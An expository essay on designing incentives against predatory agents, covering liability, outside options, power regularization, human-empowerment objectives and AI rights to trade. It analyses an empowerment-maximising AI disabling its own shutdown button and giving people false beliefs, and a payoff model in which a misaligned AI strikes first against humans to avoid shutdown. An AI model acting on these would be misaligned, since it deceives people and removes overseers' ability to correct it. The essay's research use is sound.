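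B may get nothing because nobody saw who lit the fire, or because the court makes one of the errors common in detection. Larger awards can make up for this. If B wins only a quarter of the time, an award above 12 still deters A, because A expects to pay more than the 3 it gains compared with buying the filter. But if A can pay no more than the 7 it earned, no award will deter it unless q, B's chance of winning, is above 3/7, or about 43%.

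Compensation deters best when a predator destroys more than it gains. The fire costs B 6 and earns A only 3 more than the filter would, so compensation would still deter A if a court missed almost half of all fires. In the forced share sale, the trader gained the same 32 that the fund lost, so even a 99% chance of having to compensate the fund would leave the trader slightly ahead on average.

Strict rules can also deter honest competition. In the third row of the table, the court sometimes mistakes the filter for an attack on C and fines A. Buying the filter then earns A less than doing nothing, so A won't buy it. This happens whenever the rate of wrongful fines is above one in six. A burns the bridge instead, because that earns 3.4 and doing nothing earns 3. The same 60% chance of compensation prevented the fire when the court made no mistakes about filters.

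If a court promised never to penalise a better product, it would protect the ordinary filter, but also the filter that costs 5 and is profitable only because it ruins C. Strict rules do the least damage when they cover acts an honest competitor never needs, such as arson, false listings, or telling customers that a rival has closed.

If A is a program, its owner pays any fine. A program that learned to maximise sales revenue will behave as if q were zero until the owner subtracts the fines from its reward or replaces the program.

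### Exits that the predator can't close

A second crossing that A can't damage has the same effect as the public boat in the earlier experiment. It keeps B's surplus at 6, so A earns 1 from the fire and 3 from doing nothing. Nobody has to detect the fire, prove a motive or collect a fine.

The drawback is that somebody has to pay for the crossing in advance, even if A would never have lit a fire. If A would have lit one, the crossing raises the village's total surplus from 7 to 10, because A buys the filter instead, so the village gains if the crossing costs less than 3. But B alone would pay up to 6 for it. If it costs 4, B will build it and the village will end up with 6, less than the 7 it would have had after the fire. Self-defence can therefore waste resources, as an attack can. The cost is easier to justify when many buyers share a crossing or when it lasts for years.

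A second bridge does not protect B if A can burn it as easily as the first, because burning both would earn A 5, still more than it would earn from the filter. Burning three would earn A only 3, less than the filter would, so B is safe with three ordinary bridges or with one that won't burn. B also has to know about the extra crossing. Otherwise, A could profit by telling B that every route was closed.

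Giving a target alternatives works against predators that profit from its lack of them. In the Gathering game, a player profits when its rival stops picking apples, so the equivalent remedy is a larger supply of apples. Alternatives don't help against an agent that wants to be ahead of everyone else.

### Changing what the agent wants

A designer can also change what A values. Giving B's surplus a weight of k in A's objective makes the fire less attractive by 6k, just as making A compensate B with probability k would. With the filter available, any k above ½ is enough. The designer needs a way to measure B's surplus, and the objective has to include everyone else A might harm.

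A simpler approach is to stop rewarding rank. Under the bonus of 1,000 described earlier, each worker put in 10 units of effort and destroyed 5 units of the other's output. An employer who instead paid each worker 10 per unit of their own output would get the same effort, and neither worker would gain from sabotage. If a developer needs to compare AI agents, it can run each one in its own copy of the task, so that none can reach the others.

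But an agent can be a predator without caring about rank. A burned the bridge to increase its own profit, and the players in Gathering earned points only for their own apples. Absolute rewards remove the gain from being ahead, but an agent can still reduce another's agency to get a higher price or an extra apple.

### Agents that avoid depending on others

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem from the target's side. They train agents to avoid situations in which another agent could do them a lot of harm. They define the power that agent j has over agent i as:

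> power of j over i = i's expected reward if everyone follows their usual policy − i's expected reward if j does its worst to i for one step

After that one step, j returns to its usual policy. If all of j's actions would hurt i equally, j has no power over i by this definition, because nothing j chooses makes a difference. Each agent then maximises:

> task reward − λ × (others' power over it, added up over all steps)

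The number λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for safety. Suppose B can cross the river on A's ferry for free or on an independent bridge with a toll of 1. The ferry gives B a surplus of 6, all of which A could take away by refusing to row or to sell. The bridge gives B a surplus of 5, which A can't take away. B's objective is worth 6 − 6λ with the ferry and 5 with the bridge, so B pays the toll if λ is above ⅙.

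The agent has to apply the penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after somebody has misbehaved. Li and Dennis point out that otherwise, because the definition allows only one bad step, an agent would start trusting its partners again as soon as one of them misbehaved.

They prove that a stable set of such policies always exists in a finite game, where stable means that no agent could improve its own balance of reward and safety by changing its policy alone. Nash's theorem doesn't give this directly, because each agent's payoff now depends on what others could do as well as on what they actually do. The proof goes around the difficulty:

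1. Build a second game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over one of an agent's partners for a single step and does its worst.
2. Show that an agent's expected reward in this second game equals its task reward minus λ times the others' power over it.
3. The second game has ordinary payoffs, so it has a Nash equilibrium, which one can find by working backwards from the last step.
4. The same policies are stable in the original game.

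The proof also suggests a training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR). During training, a partner occasionally acts to harm the agent as much as it can, and the agent learns to limit the damage. The second method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates at every step how much harm a partner could have done and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that the trainer can reset to see what would have happened.

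Li and Dennis tested both methods in a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players make soup. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a private pot, and they share another that is closer. They make the most soups, nine, when one agent uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot. But the agent using its private pot could then ruin a soup in the shared pot by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can interfere with the other. In a second version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points.

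| Version and method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The figures are averages over five training runs. With soup, both methods reduced the reward by about a tenth and the agents' exposure by roughly half or more. With explosions, only PRIM worked. The possible loss was so large that λ was set at 0.0001, so SBPR's agents met a hostile partner in only about one step in 10,000, too rarely to learn reliably from it.

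In these tests both agents had the same reward, so neither could gain by ruining the other's soup. The proof also covers games with conflicting interests, which the experiments didn't test. In such games the penalty could create a predatory incentive. Suppose B could break A's window, which would reduce A's reward by 5, but never would. With λ at ½, that possibility lowers A's objective by 2.5, so A would give up as much as 2.5 in reward to make B unable to break the window. An agent penalised for being vulnerable to others can protect itself by keeping away from them or by reducing what they can do, and the objective gives it no reason to prefer keeping away.

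### Agents that value other people's power

Later work has tried rewarding an AI agent for the power of the people around it, which is very different from rewarding it for its own. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for their own power by training them to seek states from which they could carry out many skills. One agent built itself a house in the game *Crafter*. Gathering resources is harmless when nobody else needs them.

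Adding up two people's empowerment, as the assistant in the earlier grid experiments did, still lets a large gain for one outweigh a loss to the other. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that makes this harder. They first measure each person's power:

> W = log₂ Σ (probability of reaching the goal)²

The sum covers all the goals the person might have, and the AI doesn't guess which one they actually have. Somebody who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so B's power fell when the bridge started dropping B in the river half the time. It fell to 1.32 bits, counting the river as one more possible goal, while B's ordinary empowerment stayed at 1.58 bits.

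The AI then combines the scores of all the people it affects. Leaving out an adjustment for how power changes over time, its reward is:

> reward = −Σ 2^(−W)

A person with no bits of power contributes −1 to the reward, a person with 1 bit −½, and a person with unlimited power 0. Taking away somebody's last choice between two options therefore lowers the reward by ½, and no gain to one other person who already has 1 bit can make up for it. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and an action would give one of them another bit and take 0.6 bits from the other. The sum of their power would rise by 0.4 bits, but the reward would fall by 0.008.

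The protection is weaker when several people gain from one person's loss. Two people who each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits would together outweigh one person's loss of their last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes a theorem that shows how to strengthen the protection. If the exponent is −ξW instead of −W, a person's last choice is safe against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. Protecting one villager against a thousand neighbours would require a ξ of about 10, and the AI would then give almost all its attention to whoever had the least power.

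In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a person stands behind a locked door in a grid, and a robot that doesn't know where the person wants to go learns to maximise the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Nobody else was in the grid to be harmed, so the result shows that the objective can produce useful help but is little evidence about predation. The 2026 paper has proofs and worked examples but no experiments, and it leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power. An assistant might therefore empower A without allowing for what A would do to B, although the objective penalises inequality, which makes the assistant less likely to give people the means to harm others.

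Heitzig and Potham predict some troubling side effects. They expect that such a system would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would have less power without its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. In both cases, taking something from people without asking would increase the system's reward. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power by its own measure. They also call for independent attempts to break the scheme, because a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could lead the system into wishful thinking.

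The measure can also fail to detect a predator because it does not account for what people want. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use the measure as a limit on an agent with some other aim. If A had to maximise its profit without reducing B's score, it could burn the bridge and open the useless stalls described earlier. This would raise B's score and still let A charge 10. A separate limit for each important option would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which options are important.

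Power is even harder to measure in a system that works through text. In the grid game where Song and colleagues knew the true values, their estimates of empowerment were off by 0.7% to 28%. When they gave a language model the full definition and the data and asked it for the scores directly, its scores were too high because it counted varied outcomes as control. An agent rewarded on such scores could increase its reward by making the world more confusing.

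### Rights to trade

Penalties deter only those with something to lose. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI that has goals people don't want and could plausibly defeat them, though not without risk. People would like to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so threatening to punish it for attacking adds nothing to what it already expects. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are:

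| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A promise to treat the AI well doesn't solve this. Suppose people could gain 5,000 by controlling an obedient AI, and promised it protections worth 1,500. The AI would prefer that to fighting, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But they would gain another 1,500 by breaking the promise, so the AI has no reason to believe it. If controlling an obedient AI gained people only 3,999, no promise would work even if both sides kept it. The AI would want more than 1,000, which would leave people with less than 3,000.

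Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Courts could enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. Property rights stop others from seizing what the AI earns. The right to sue matters because an offer from somebody who can destroy you without legal consequences is more like a threat.

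In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. That supports the general idea, though the trial's participants weren't deciding whether to destroy anyone.

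The calculation treats a trade years from now as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if later trades counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more of them. But if each trade is worth 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if each trade is worth at least 99.94% of the one before. With daily trades, this condition holds if later earnings lose no more than about 20% of their value per year, which is plausible. With one trade a year, it would require almost perfect patience.

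Fear also remains a problem, because the best response to an attack is to attack. If each side would earn 5,001 from trading for good, it should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other won't attack at once. That threshold falls to just over 50% if trade would earn each side 6,000, and to just over 10% at 14,000. Trade is therefore much safer when both sides expect to gain far more from it than from war.

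The game also has only two players, even when repeated trades extend it beyond the single round of the first version. In practice, "humans" would be many companies and governments, any of which might attack an AI that the others were happy to trade with. Suppose each of ten groups has a 0.01% chance of attacking after any trade. With one group, the AI could expect to earn about 30,000 from trade before an attack. With ten, it could expect only about 3,000, so it would do better to strike first. More players can also help, if the peaceful ones restrain the others or defend the victim.

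Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable long after AI systems become better at most tasks, but they accept that their proposal fails if human work loses its value. A predator can also use contracts to reduce another agent's options, as when A paid one buyer to sign away its right to deal with C and left the other buyer with no alternative. AI systems with the right to make contracts would therefore also need to be subject to competition law.

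### When the enforcer is the predator

Courts and contracts depend on an enforcer strong enough to take 6 from A, and that enforcer could also take 6 from B. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a stationary bandit, who controls one territory, takes less and keeps other bandits out so that people keep producing goods he can take.

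Villagers are better off under a stationary bandit than a roving one, but by less than one might hope. Suppose they would produce 100 if nobody took anything, and their output falls by 1 for each percentage point the ruler takes. The ruler collects the most by taking half, so the villagers produce 50 and keep 25.

Suppose they can also move freely to the next valley, where the ruler takes only 20%. Their own ruler can't take more than that without losing them, so he collects 16 instead of 25. He would now pay up to 9 to close the road. He has the same incentive as A has with the bridge, and the remedy is again to have somebody else control the road.

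Dividing power in this way can also weaken liability. If the village requires two independent bodies to agree before anybody has to pay compensation, it is harder for either body to rob B, but also harder for B to win a fair claim. If B's chance of recovering its loss falls from 60% to 45%, burning the bridge earns A 4.3 on average, more than the filter does, so liability no longer deters A from burning it.
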